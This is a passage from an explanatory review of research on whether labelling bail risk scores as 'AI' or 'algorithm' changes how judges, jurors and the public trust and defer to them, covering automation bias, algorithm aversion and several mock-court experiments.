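| Tool's true typical error | Judge ignores score (weight 0) | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Judge adopts score (weight 1) |
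|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20.0 | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| 10 points | 20.0 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

In the top row, the label raises the judge's typical error from 14.1 to 16.5 points, but she still does better than a judge who ignores the tool. Trusting a tool too much makes a judge less accurate than trusting it the right amount, though she can still be more accurate than she would be without it.

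The nine-point difference affects the defendant only if it moves the judge's estimate across her threshold for setting cash bail. If she sets cash bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%, the label leads her to set it instead of releasing him on a promise. If her threshold is 40% or 60%, her decision is the same with or without the label.

In practice, the judge's and the tool's errors are probably related, because both rely on the defendant's criminal record. If an old conviction is missing from it, both estimates will be too low. When the errors have covariance C, a measure of how far they move together, the best weight on the tool is (J − C) ÷ (J + T − 2C). If the judge is typically off by 20 points and the tool by 10, with a correlation of 0.5, C is 100 and the best weight is 1. The judge should then drop her own estimate and adopt the tool's 60%. If both are typically off by 20 points,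 the best weight is still 0.5. For a judge who accounts for the related errors, the label would therefore move the answer by 15 points, from 45% to 60%.

Judges don't do this arithmetic in court, and nobody can look up an individual defendant's "true" risk. The model is mainly useful for showing that calling a label effect good or bad requires first measuring how accurate the tool and the judge are.

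### Too much trust or too little?

Much therefore depends on whether people start out trusting machines too much or too little. Woods argues that people trust machines too little because of what he calls robophobia, a bias against "robots, algorithms, and other nonhuman deciders". He thinks a machine should be judged by whether it does better than the people it would replace, but that people tend to demand perfection. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human doctor even when told that the computer was more effective. He also cites a survey in which judges assigned more responsibility to self-driving cars than to human-driven ones for the same conduct, and awarded the victims more damages.

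Woods applies this to bail. He considers human bail decisions biased and erratic, and finds convincing evidence that algorithms are at least as good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who found mixed results in direct comparisons, are more cautious. Woods suggests that courts could use algorithms by default unless there is a compelling due process argument against doing so. He also describes a 2020 California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Opponents likened the tools to the software that large technology companies use to target advertising. The measure failed, which could have had many causes, and the bail industry had strong reasons to oppose it, but the opposition campaign evidently expected a technological label to reduce trust.

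Most of this evidence is about whether people want a machine to do the job, while automation-bias research looks at what they do once they have one. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flight task that required them to respond to gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

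The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though an instrument they knew to be reliable contradicted each one.

These students thought the aid was right about 81% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Under the weighting model, people who underrate a tool should defer to it too little, but the students followed most of its wrong prompts. A likely explanation is that they had stopped looking at the gauges. If judges over-rely on scores for the same reason, changing how intelligent they think the tool is may have little effect on how much they rely on it.

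Skitka's experiment also supports part of Woods's case. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, so taking the aid away would have made them less accurate overall. Woods writes that "Pro-robot bias is no better than antirobot bias," and accepts that automation bias exists and that people sometimes prefer a machine's advice.

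It is hard to say whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is more common in court. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have studied automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts, often of human behavior. Bail decisions rely on forecasts, which supports Woods's view. They also cite evidence that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias, and many US judges stand for election. But crowded bail dockets put judges under time pressure, which encourages over-reliance.

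Researchers sometimes find signs of both too little and too much reliance on AI in the same data. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, note that people working with an AI system often do worse than the system alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But a look at individual decisions may show that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

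Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. They look only at cases in which the person and the system disagree, and they distinguish following the system at the wrong overall rate from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree about 100 defendants, and the ideal decision-maker would side with the tool in 60 cases. The judge also sides with it in 60, but in 20 of those her own view was more likely to be right, and she overrode the tool in 20 others where she should have followed it. She trusts the tool at the right overall rate but chooses the worse option 40 times. Calling the tool "AI" might make her side with it more or less often, but it wouldn't help her tell which scores to doubt.

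## What happens to trust and reliance when only a system's name changes?

To separate a label effect from a source effect, researchers have to describe the same system to different people and change only its name. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested both effects in one experiment, so the sizes of the two effects can be compared.

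### One system, many names

Langer and colleagues first looked at what people associate with the names alone. They recruited 397 adults online, mostly in the UK, and had each rate one of ten terms on scales from 1 to 5. "Artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01 for competence and "sophisticated statistical model" 3.44. "Computer" averaged 4.23, so a term doesn't need to suggest intelligence to sound capable.

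The system's name changed how people rated its competence on broad questions, such as whether it had great potential or could adapt to changing situations. The names made no significant difference when the same participants rated how well it would do 13 specific tasks compared with a human. The change in general beliefs could still be a first step toward a label effect in court, but one of the 13 tasks was predicting whether convicted offenders would reoffend. Participants rated machines at about 2.5 on that task, where 3 meant "as good as a human".

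People may therefore think AI can do a lot without expecting it to predict crime any better than a statistical model. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers estimated each name's effect across all 13 tasks together, so they could have missed a difference in only one task. They also suspect that asking for a comparison with humans led participants to group all the names together as "not a human".

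In a second experiment, 622 other people read a short story about a workplace decision. In one version, the decision-maker assigned a factory worker named Chris to check a machine part. In the other, it evaluated Chris's performance in a customer service center from recordings of his calls. The story called the decision-maker either "a manager" or one of six names for a machine, and said it decided "autonomously without human intervention". Each participant read one version and rated trust and fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages.

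| Decision-maker | Trust: evaluating | Trust: assigning | Fairness: evaluating | Fairness: assigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
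| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

When the task was evaluating Chris, "artificial intelligence" was rated lowest on both trust and fairness. Participants trusted it 1.19 points less than the statistical model, a gap of almost one standard deviation, and 2.13 points less than the manager. In this task, renaming the machine made more than half as much difference to trust as replacing it with a person. Only 40 to 48 people read each version, so some of the smaller gaps could be chance. "Artificial intelligence" did not differ significantly from "automated system" or "computer program".

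For assigning maintenance work, participants trusted the statistical model least and AI slightly more. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that the word "AI" lowers trust. The task affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was 2.46 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, about twice the largest gap between any two machine names.

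Researchers studying the same system could also reach different conclusions about whether people trust it less than a manager, depending on what they call it. When the task was assigning work, participants trusted an "algorithm" significantly less than a manager, but the difference between a "computer program" and a manager was not significant.

Bail resembles the evaluation task more than the maintenance task, because a risk score assesses a person. If the pattern carried over, calling the PSA "AI" would lower people's trust in it. But these participants rated their trust in a fictional decision and made no decisions themselves. They also knew almost nothing about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues expect names to matter less when people have specific information, such as how accurate the system was in testing.

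### Human-like and plain descriptions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, changed more of the wording. They invented eight pairs of products and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. The human-like version used words that suggest a mind or a body, and the plain version avoided them. For example, an email assistant was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. For each pair, participants saw a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, then chose which product they would trust more for their own use or which would give better results. Some participants answered both questions.

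The study had 954 participants. When choosing a product for their own use, they picked the one with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%), a difference from half that could be due to chance. The result was almost the same when they were asked which product would give better results. Human-like wording had a small advantage for some types of product, such as recommender systems.

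One pair compared two legal tools, Judy and JurisDecide. Inie and colleagues report that people favored the plain description of Judy but the human-like description of JurisDecide. This is probably an artifact of uneven group sizes. A plain Judy always appeared next to a human-like JurisDecide, and 346 people saw that combination, while only 274 saw the reverse. The larger group therefore added more choices for both the plain Judy and the human-like JurisDecide. Judy was chosen by 50% of the people who saw its plain description and 47% of those who saw its human-like one, a difference that could easily be chance.

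The participants' comments suggest one way plain wording can raise trust. Someone who chose the plainly worded JurisDecide explained that it "doesn't use neural networks" and was therefore probably more accurate. The researchers had only replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", so this person didn't recognize a technology they distrusted.

These choices measure stated trust, and nobody had to rely on a product. Participants also had to pick one product from each pair, and many wrote that they had chosen the lesser of two evils. Such a forced choice can show which description people prefer, but not whether either would make them more willing to use such a tool.

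Surveys of attitudes are similarly mixed. Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon, in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 552 people about their anxiety and found that they reacted more favorably to "computers" than to "robots" or "new technologies". HealthExec's *Name game* describes a survey of 93 clinical staff at the Mayo Clinic, whose attitudes to decision support were about the same whether the researchers called it AI or "augmented human intelligence". Clinicians resemble judges more than the general public does, since they also make consequential decisions about other people. But both names in the survey contain "intelligence", so it can't show how clinicians would react to a tool called a "checklist".

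### When people can take the advice

The study closest to the question about courts is *AI Washing* (Leffrang and Mueller, 2023), which concerns companies that relabel simple statistical models as AI. The researchers asked participants to estimate numbers, gave them advice labeled "AI" or "statistical model", and measured how much of it they used. According to Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, the two experiments had 120 participants in total. The researchers offered rewards so that participants would take the task seriously, but nobody else's freedom or money depended on the answers.

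Participants reported seeing the algorithms differently depending on the label, but the labels had no significant effect on how much advice they took. When the advice supposedly came from a person, however, participants took more of it if the label suggested greater expertise, even though the advice was the same. This makes the result for algorithms more convincing, because it shows that people were reading the labels and that the method could detect an effect.

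The source effect in these experiments also depended on labels. Leffrang reports that participants favored algorithms over students but not over experts. A finding that people "prefer algorithms to humans" may therefore depend as much on which humans are in the comparison as on the algorithms.

The experiments don't rule out a small effect of the "AI" label. In the earlier example, the label raised a judge's weight on the score from 0.5 to 0.8, and an experiment with 120 participants would very likely detect a change that large. It might miss a change from 0.50 to 0.53. A change that small would rarely matter in court. In the same example, it would move the judge's final estimate from 45% to 45.9%.

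Other experiments show that names can change behavior. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared "algorithm" with "chatbot". In the first study, 115 people only stated their preferences. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to different terms and also measured how much weight they gave the advice. People preferred the "algorithm" and were more likely to follow its advice, both when predicting stock prices and when judging romantic attraction.

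In this study, participants' stated preferences matched their behavior. But "chatbot", unlike "algorithm", suggests a program built for conversation, which seems an odd choice for forecasting a stock price, and courts don't call their risk scores chatbots. The study is good evidence that a name can affect deference, but not that "AI" would affect it more than "checklist" does.

A name can also imply something about how a system works. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people, who had financial incentives to do well on money or health tasks. Participants used an algorithm more when its label said that it was "learning", meaning that its predictions became more precise over time. If the label is accurate, that is a good reason to rely on the algorithm more. But a judge who assumed that anything called "AI" learns might also rely more on a fixed formula,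 such as the PSA, if it were called "AI".

A system's name may also affect people differently after the system makes an error. In *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, Candrian and Scherer (2023) report three studies in which consumers reacted more favorably to an error if the researchers had described the system as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". The researchers link this to the belief that AI is complex and learns by itself, while an algorithm follows simple rules. People may more easily excuse a complex system's mistake, or may expect a system that learns not to repeat it.

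This goes against the idea that an impressive name leads to greater disappointment. If police rearrest some of the people a judge released on low scores, she might keep trusting the tool longer if she thinks of it as AI than if she thinks of it as a form.

### An "AI-assisted" mouse

In AI placebo studies, researchers tell people that AI is helping them when nothing about the system has changed. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary mouse. Each student did this three times: once without AI, once with "predictive AI" that would supposedly correct jerky movements, and once with AI that would supposedly respond to signals from the body. For the body-signal version, students rested one hand on a fake sensor. None suspected a deception, even when an interviewer asked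 about it.

Before each round, students predicted on a scale from 1 to 7 how well they would do compared with the other versions. Their predictions averaged 3.61 for the ordinary mouse, 5.57 for predictive AI and 5.64 for the body sensor. Their performance hardly changed. A combined measure of speed and accuracy was 5.54 bits per second with the ordinary mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the two sham versions. Error rates were between 8% and 9% with all three. Afterwards, students did not rate the sham versions as significantly easier to use or less tiring, although several said in interviews that the predictive version felt smoother or faster.

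The students had a real task, but they had no advice to accept or reject. A judge who expects a score to be accurate can move a decision closer to it, while expecting help does little for someone who already knows how to use a mouse. The lack of an effect on performance is therefore weak evidence about deference. The rise in expectations is more relevant, though asking students to compare the versions may have contributed to it. The study was also too small to detect slight changes in performance, and von Felten and colleagues note that earlier placebo studies had mixed results, with some finding faster reactions.

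### From a trust rating to a bail decision

Langer and colleagues asked about a system that decides alone, but a judge who receives a risk score makes the final decision herself, so the low ratings in the evaluation task don't show that calling a tool "AI" makes judges defer less. A judge might strongly object to a machine setting bail and still find its estimate useful. Ratings of a tool also don't measure other influences on reliance, such as time pressure and anchoring.

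No known formula converts points on a trust scale into weight of advice, and a change in one doesn't always come with a change in the other. Leffrang and Mueller's participants saw the labeled algorithms differently but took similar amounts of advice from them. Experiments with legal professionals have also found gaps between stated trust and behavior.

Even the experiments that measured advice-taking answer only part of the question, because the average weight of advice doesn't measure whether people followed the right advice. A label could make decisions worse without changing the average if it led people to follow more of the wrong scores and fewer of the correct ones.

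None of these experiments tested judges, so it is also uncertain how far the findings apply to them. Most participants were students or members of the public who encountered an unfamiliar system once, with nobody's liberty at stake. A judge may see the same instrument in hundreds of cases, along with the defendant's record and the answers behind the score. If Langer and colleagues are right that specific information weakens the effect of a name, the name should influence her less. But she may also hear the tool called AI for years in training courses and in the news, which could affect her more than one sentence in an online study affects a participant.

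Researchers could test this directly by giving judges identical case files and scores and randomly varying only the printout's heading: "AI", "statistical model" or "checklist". Some files would need to contain a scoring error that an attentive judge could find, so that the test could show whether the heading causes automation bias.

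## Do legal professionals and jurors give machine advice more weight than human advice?

The experiments that varied what a tool was called mostly tested students or members of the public. Kennedy and colleagues recruited people who had worked in law or law enforcement and asked them to estimate defendants' risk, which is closer to what a judge does with a score. They varied who had supposedly given the advice but did not compare two names for the same machine, so their results concern only the effect of the advice's source.

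### Eight defendants and three advisers

The 1,019 participants answered online in October and November 2022. They read short profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile listed the defendant's sex, age, charge, past convictions and juvenile record. The researchers used only defendants whom COMPAS had scored between 3 and 8, to avoid obvious cases. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another felony within two years.

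They then saw another estimate and could revise their own. The researchers picked one of three sources at random and described it in these words:

- a "previous survey of 286 people like yourself"
- a "judge with more than 10 years of experience" in "adjudicating criminal charges of both adults and minors"
- an "algorithm developed by computer scientists and criminal justice researchers", with its rating "based on a statistical analysis of thousands of past defendant records"

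All three groups received the same number as advice, so anchoring should have affected them about equally. Any systematic difference between the groups must therefore come from how the source was described.

Participants gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more weight than the survey. These percentages appear to be differences on the 0-to-1 scale, so the algorithm's weight of advice was about 0.06 higher than the judge's, which is a small difference. In the earlier example, a participant moved from 40% to 45% after seeing an estimate of 60%. If that estimate had come from a judge, she would have moved to 46.2% after seeing the same estimate from an algorithm.

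The researchers also measured how far each final estimate was from the advice. Estimates were about six percentage points further from the survey's advice than from the judge's. They were about one point closer to the algorithm's advice than to the judge's, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The two measures can give different results because each has a weakness. Distance depends partly on how far from the advice people started, which adds noise. Weight of advice corrects for the starting point, but when the advice is 60%, it counts a move from 58% to 60% as full acceptance, just like a move from 20% to 60%. The evidence that participants preferred the algorithm to the judge is therefore modest, but the evidence that they preferred both to the survey is strong.

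79% of participants gave the advice less than half the weight, so their final estimates stayed closer to their own first estimate than to any adviser's. They should have given it at least half if their own errors were at least as large as the adviser's and unrelated to them. People who know only a few facts about a stranger probably don't predict better than a good statistical tool, so these participants may have deferred too little. But the researchers did not measure whether moving toward the advice made the estimates more accurate. To detect automation bias, they would have had to plant errors in the advice.

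The low weight participants gave the survey also suggests that people don't simply rank sources by accuracy. Averaging 286 estimates cancels out many individual mistakes. Kennedy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in which online participants who saw similar profiles predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Participants in the new study may therefore have discounted the survey more than it deserved.

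### Legal professionals and the public

Members of the public had responded in much the same way. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reported experiments on forecasts of political events and of reoffending. In the national sample, participants also gave an algorithm about 6% more weight than they gave a judge, and 72% gave the advice less than half the weight. The two groups differed most clearly on the survey, which legal professionals gave 12% less weight than they gave the judge, and the public 7% less.

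Kennedy and colleagues had several reasons to expect legal professionals to favor algorithms, including their education and their experience with such tools at work. The gap between algorithm and judge was about the same in both samples, so neither seems to have made much difference. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers surveyed the two groups at different times.

The national study also tested whether people favor algorithms because they think machines are more accurate. Participants trusted algorithms more than other sources even when the researchers told them that humans were just as good at the task. This suggests that something besides expected accuracy affects their trust, unless they didn't believe the researchers.

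The average may also hide differences between people. Waggoner and Kennedy (2022), in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*, ran a similar experiment with 395 online workers and measured their "need for cognition", roughly how much a person enjoys thinking and learning. People who scored higher gave the algorithm more weight. The results imply that people at the bottom of the 1-to-5 scale gave the algorithm slightly less weight than they gave the judge, and people at the top gave it about 0.11 more, but these estimates are imprecise.

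Waggoner and Kennedy showed some participants advice close to the COMPAS score and others random numbers, and found no difference in the results. If people respond to random advice the same way, they are probably not checking whether it fits the defendant.

### What people wrote and what they did

After the forecasting task, Kennedy and colleagues asked participants why they had or hadn't trusted the advice. Their replies did not always match their behavior. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed all of their estimates to match the algorithm's. Another wrote "Algorithms are good" but had given the algorithm's advice no weight.

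Researchers distinguish stated trust, which is what people say about a source, from behavioral trust, which is their willingness to use its advice. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that legal professionals express skepticism about algorithms but rely on them anyway. Some participants clearly did both, but the average results are less contradictory than this conclusion suggests.

The researchers used software to rate the tone of the comments, and those about the algorithm scored slightly more positive than those about the judge or the survey. The algorithm therefore did slightly better than the other advisers in both the comments and the weight people gave it. It still drew a lot of skepticism, and most people gave it less than half the weight. The contradiction appears mainly when one compares people's general skepticism of the algorithm with how much they used it relative to other advisers.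 The quoted participants show that individuals can be inconsistent, but not how common this is.

At the end of the survey, all participants commented on the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing, and the comments were more negative than positive. Many felt that algorithms miss the human element, much as judges did in the National Judicial College's survey. People with that view may still use an algorithm's estimate in a particular case.

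Waggoner and Kennedy measured stated trust more systematically, with eight questions about automation. People with a high need for cognition reported more trust and gave the algorithm more weight. Agreeable people also reported more trust but did not give the algorithm more weight. A trust questionnaire may therefore predict reliance for some people but not others.

### A search warrant and a prison sentence

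Kennedy and colleagues gave the same participants two more tasks, and how the machine ranked depended on the task and on which human sources it was compared with. In the first task, participants imagined being a judge deciding whether to issue a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. An anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program had identified the suspect with 75% certainty. Participants rated how likely they were to issue the warrant.

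Support was almost identical for the eyewitness and the facial recognition program, and about 5% higher for each than for the informant. The researchers nonetheless write in their introduction that participants relied on the software more than on eyewitnesses.

In the other task, participants chose a prison sentence of between 1 and 20 years for a defendant with no criminal record who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser called him low-risk and recommended two. The adviser was a probation officer, the prosecutors, an experienced judge, or an "algorithm developed by judges and computer scientists".

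Participants stayed closest to the recommended two years when the recommendation came from the probation officer or the prosecutors. They chose sentences further from it, by similar amounts, when it came from the judge or the algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people may trust algorithms to make forecasts but not to decide on punishment, and that participants may have been more skeptical because US courts don't yet use AI to recommend sentence lengths. Both ideas might explain why the algorithm had less influence than the probation officer, but not why the judge also had less.

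They also suggest that advice may be more convincing when it goes against the adviser's usual leaning, which would explain more of the pattern. Prosecutors usually ask for harsh sentences, so when they recommend two years for a crime that normally carries at least five, they probably have a good reason. Participants may have thought the same about the probation officer. If so, each adviser's motives mattered more to them than whether the adviser was a machine.

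The sentencing task also provides weaker evidence than the forecasting task because participants did not choose a sentence before seeing the recommendation, and every group received advice. The results therefore show which adviser's recommendation people ended up closest to, but not how far any adviser moved them.

### Machine, data and authority

Computer scientists and criminal justice researchers had built the algorithm in the forecasting task, and it used thousands of past cases, whereas the judge had only experience. Some participants may have given the algorithm more weight because it was a machine, others because experts had designed it, and others because thousands of records seemed better evidence than one person's career.

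The participants' comments suggest that the data was one reason they trusted the algorithm. One trusted it "because of the statistical analysis which had been performed", and another because it could search a great amount of data for patterns. Neither reason requires believing that the tool is intelligent. It is also sensible to give more weight to a large body of evidence if the evidence is good, whether a person or a machine analyzes it.

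To separate these explanations, researchers could also test advice from a team of criminologists who had analyzed the same thousands of records. If participants gave the team's advice as much weight as the algorithm's, they would not be favoring the algorithm because it is a machine. Researchers could also describe an algorithm without mentioning its developers or data.

The human advice was also unusual because the judge gave only a percentage, without reasons. People expect roughly that from an algorithm, but real judges and lawyers normally explain why they think a defendant is dangerous. The experiment therefore left out what may be the most persuasive part of human advice.

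The study could not test whether the label "AI" affects people's judgments, because the researchers used the word "algorithm" for every participant who received the machine's forecast. They explain that AI is hard to define and that people recognize "algorithm" more easily. They use the two words interchangeably in the article, so a reader who sees "AI" in the abstract could easily think that participants had seen it too.

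The study also can't show how judges respond, because only 2.8% of participants, about 29 people, had ever been judges, too few to analyze separately. Many others had been lawyers or law students (42%), paralegals (31%) or law enforcement officers (29%), and some had held several of these roles. The researchers could not limit the sample to people who worked on criminal cases.

The results did not differ significantly between the occupations compared, which is some reason to expect judges to behave similarly. But judges might see the human adviser, an experienced judge, as a colleague rather than the authority he is to a paralegal. Even some lawyers were unimpressed. One with almost 40 years in practice mentioned a local judge who "was in diapers when I passed the bar".

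### Jurors in Japan

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) directly compared a judge with an AI in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*. In two experiments with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, they asked members of the public to imagine being lay judges, the citizens who decide the verdict and sentence together with professional judges in serious criminal trials in Japan.

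The participants read about a killing and then saw two sentencing recommendations, one from a veteran judge and one from an AI that had learned from a great deal of case law. Both had supposedly received the same information about the defendant. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence, and for the other half it was the reverse. Participants then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

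Watamura and colleagues also varied how sympathetic the defendant was. In one experiment, a woman had killed her husband either because he regularly beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the other, a man had killed his mother either because she was terminally ill and wanted to die or because she was pressing him to move out. The researchers expected people to side with the judge in the more sympathetic cases, which seem to call for human understanding.

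The two experiments found no sign that machine advice gets more weight than human advice. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made no significant difference in either one. Sentences were much more lenient for the sympathetic defendants, averaging 3.43 against 5.20 in the husband case and 3.64 against 5.98 in the mother case.

Watamura and colleagues interpret this as equal deference to the judge and the AI, but people who ignored both would have produced the same result. Suppose participants would give an average rating of 4 without advice. They would still average 4 if the judge's recommendation moved them one point in one direction and the AI's moved them one point in the other, or if neither moved them. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only one recommendation or none.

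The design can still reveal a preference. If the judge's recommendation moves people by 0.5 points and the AI's by 0.3, the average is 4.2 when the judge recommends prison and 3.8 when the AI does. This 0.4-point gap is twice the 0.2-point difference in influence, because swapping the sources reverses both effects.

A nonsignificant result may also just mean that the data are too noisy to show a difference. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalyzed the data with an equivalence test. In this test, a researcher sets the largest difference that would count as negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Xie set this limit at a fifth of a standard deviation, or about half a point on the 8-point scale.

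In the husband case, the difference was 0.04 points, and the data ruled out a difference above the limit. In the mother case, the data narrowly failed to rule one out. Sentences there were an estimated 0.24 points harsher when the AI recommended prison than when the judge did. If that difference is real, the AI's recommendation moved people about 0.12 points more than the judge's. By comparison, the sympathetic facts shifted sentences by 1.76 points in the husband case and 2.37 in the mother case.

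Watamura and colleagues excluded everyone who incorrectly answered any of three yes-or-no questions about the case, such as whether the woman had used a knife. This removed more than half of the original participants, leaving 787 people in one experiment and 860 in the other. Xie also analyzed the full samples and still found no significant difference between the sources.

Earlier experiments had suggested that people prefer human judges. In one, cited by Watamura and colleagues, Hayashi and others found that citizens acting as jurors in a robbery-homicide case considered recommendations from both human experts and AI, but deferred more to the humans on heavier sentences. The new experiments therefore don't settle the question even for Japanese jurors. Their setup is even less like that of a US judge, who receives a score but no opposing recommendation from a colleague.

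### Machine learning in a mock trial

*Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021) also found that people objected to a machine without clearly making different decisions because of it. In the first study, 361 US residents read about a man convicted of setting fire to his ex-girlfriend's workplace. A neuroscientist testified about how likely the man was to offend again, based on a brain scan. Some participants read that the neuroscientist had interpreted the scan himself, and others read that machine learning software had interpreted it.

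Participants rated the software as less ethical than the neuroscientist (3.75 versus 4.48 on a 9-point scale) and were less willing to see it used in sentencing. But they considered the two about equally accurate and recommended similar punishments with both.

The similar punishments are weak evidence of equal reliance on the software and the neuroscientist, because participants did not punish a "high risk" defendant significantly more than a "low risk" one. If the assessment doesn't affect punishment, its source can't be expected to either. Participants' ratings of how likely the man was to reoffend are a better measure. The assessment had some influence on these ratings, which averaged 7.05 after a high-risk result and 6.31 after a low-risk one. That influence did not differ significantly between the software and the neuroscientist.

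A scientist presented the result in both versions, so participants who read about the software may have trusted the man who testified about it, as Fine acknowledges. People often present a machine's output in real courts too, as the probation officers in Virginia do with their worksheet.

Fine's second study, on bail, compared three methods: an interview with a forensic psychologist, a standardized checklist, and machine learning software. The 447 participants saw all three methods, each paired at random with arson, embezzlement or indecent exposure. Fine told them that every method was 90% accurate and that every defendant was "generally low risk". The table shows their average answers.

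| Question | Psychologist | Checklist | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the defendant appears in court | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| Amount of cash bail | $26,109 | $16,323 | $29,349 |
| Accuracy of the method (1–9) | 5.39 | 5.45 | 5.28 |
| Ethics of the method (1–9) | 5.60 | 5.48 | 5.20 |
| Recommendation for use (out of 100) | 72 | 64 | 54 |

Participants recommended the psychologist most strongly and machine learning least, even though they thought all three methods were similarly accurate. Their objection to machine learning therefore seems to have been mainly ethical. This objection did not affect their choice between release without bail, cash bail and jail, or how likely they thought the defendant was to appear in court.

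Participants did set higher bail with machine learning than with the checklist. Since both methods had rated the defendants low-risk, this could mean people trusted the machine learning result less. But they also set higher bail with the psychologist than with the checklist, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation. The amounts varied enormously, and the difference disappeared when Fine looked only at each participant's first case. She suggests the difference may be a fluke.

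Fine's comparison of machine learning with a checklist addresses the question about labels more directly than her comparison with a psychologist. But she described the checklist as adding up points and machine learning as using complex equations, so the two differed in method as well as name. If the trust explanation is right about how people respond to the bail amounts, the more sophisticated description made them defer less.

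### Clinical and actuarial testimony

Psychologists compared formulas with human judgment in court well before anyone called risk scores AI. In Texas death penalty cases, jurors must consider whether the defendant is likely to be violent in the future, and experts may testify about this. An expert giving clinical testimony relies on professional experience, while one giving actuarial testimony reports the result of a statistical formula. Research generally finds formulas more accurate, so jurors seeking accuracy should usually give actuarial testimony more weight.

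Krauss and Sales (2001), in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, found that mock jurors gave more weight to clinical testimony than to scientific testimony, even after they saw the opposing side challenge the expert. Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004), in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, report that Krauss and Lee (2003) found the same preference, and try to explain it with a theory that distinguishes analytical thinking from more intuitive and emotional thinking.

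Later evidence is less clear. In *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*, Cox (2014) asked students and members of the public to decide a case based loosely on a real Texas trial. The type of testimony did not significantly affect how dangerous they thought the defendant was or what sentence they chose. But they saw him as more psychopathic when a clinical expert called him a psychopath than when an expert made the same claim from actuarial evidence.

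In Cox's study, when the prosecution's expert relied on clinical experience, the defense's expert used a formula, and vice versa. As in the Japanese experiments, jurors could have given both experts equal weight or ignored both.

A human expert delivers both kinds of testimony in this research, so it does not directly test machines against people. It does show that jurors can prefer human judgment to a formula, whereas Kennedy and colleagues found a slight preference for the algorithm. One possible reason is that an expert who describes a defendant from experience can offer jurors a story about him, while the judge in the forecasting task offered only a percentage. At a bail hearing, the score is a number on a printout, but the lawyers can argue about the person. A judge may therefore find human advice more persuasive in court than participants did in the forecasting task.

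## Do people follow a risk score when it is wrong?

Kennedy and colleagues could not detect automation bias because they did not plant errors in the advice. Researchers in many other criminal-justice experiments don't plant errors either. They give participants forecasts from a realistic tool, which is sometimes wrong, and compare the participants' answers with what the defendants later did.

That comparison measures accuracy, but it can't show that anyone made a mistake by following the tool, because a sensible forecast can still turn out wrong.

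### Forecasts with ordinary errors

In one online experiment, 225 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether 40 real defendants from Broward County would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only a short profile of each defendant. A second group also saw the defendant's COMPAS score and read that COMPAS uses machine learning. A third saw all of this and a warning. People without the scores were right 54.2% of the time and people with them 51.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

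People may still have used the scores, because accuracy can stay the same when about as many answers get worse as get better. Some participants said afterwards that they had relied heavily on the scores, and others said they had disregarded them.

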